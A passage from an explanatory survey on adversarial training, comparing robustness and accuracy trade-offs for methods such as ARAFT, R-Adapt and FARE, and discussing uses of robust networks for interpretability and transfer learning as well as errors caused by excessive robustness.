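Plain adversarial training eventually reached higher robust scores than ARAFT, peaking at 56.1 and 58.3, but by then the ordinary score had fallen by at least 13 points. ARAFT lowered the ordinary score much less, though still by almost five points at its most robust.

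*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a similar improvement for vision-language models. Robustness was unevenly spread across the layers of adversarially trained models, and changes to the deep layers tended to reduce both ordinary accuracy and robustness on new data. R-Adapt, a method based on this finding, improved on FARE, a standard adversarial training method, by 10.8% in ordinary accuracy and 4.4% in robustness across 16 benchmarks, using 640 times fewer training images. These gains show that some of FARE's loss of accuracy was avoidable, but not that a model can become robust without losing any accuracy compared with ordinary training.

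### Uses of robust networks outside security

A robust network can be useful even if nobody attacks it. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss as an image to highlight the pixels that most affect a network's decision. These images matched what a person would notice much better for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. When they used a robust network to change an image gradually from one class to another, the intermediate images also looked natural.

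Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that such features make robust networks useful for other purposes, including learning new tasks. In transfer learning, researchers take a network trained on a large collection of images and retrain it on a smaller one. A network that ignores faint, fragile patterns in the first collection may learn features that are more useful for the second, even if it is less accurate on the first.

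Too much robustness can cause errors, however. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe an image in which a change with a small ℓ2 norm visibly turns the object into a different one. A classifier that resists all changes of that size must give both images the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.
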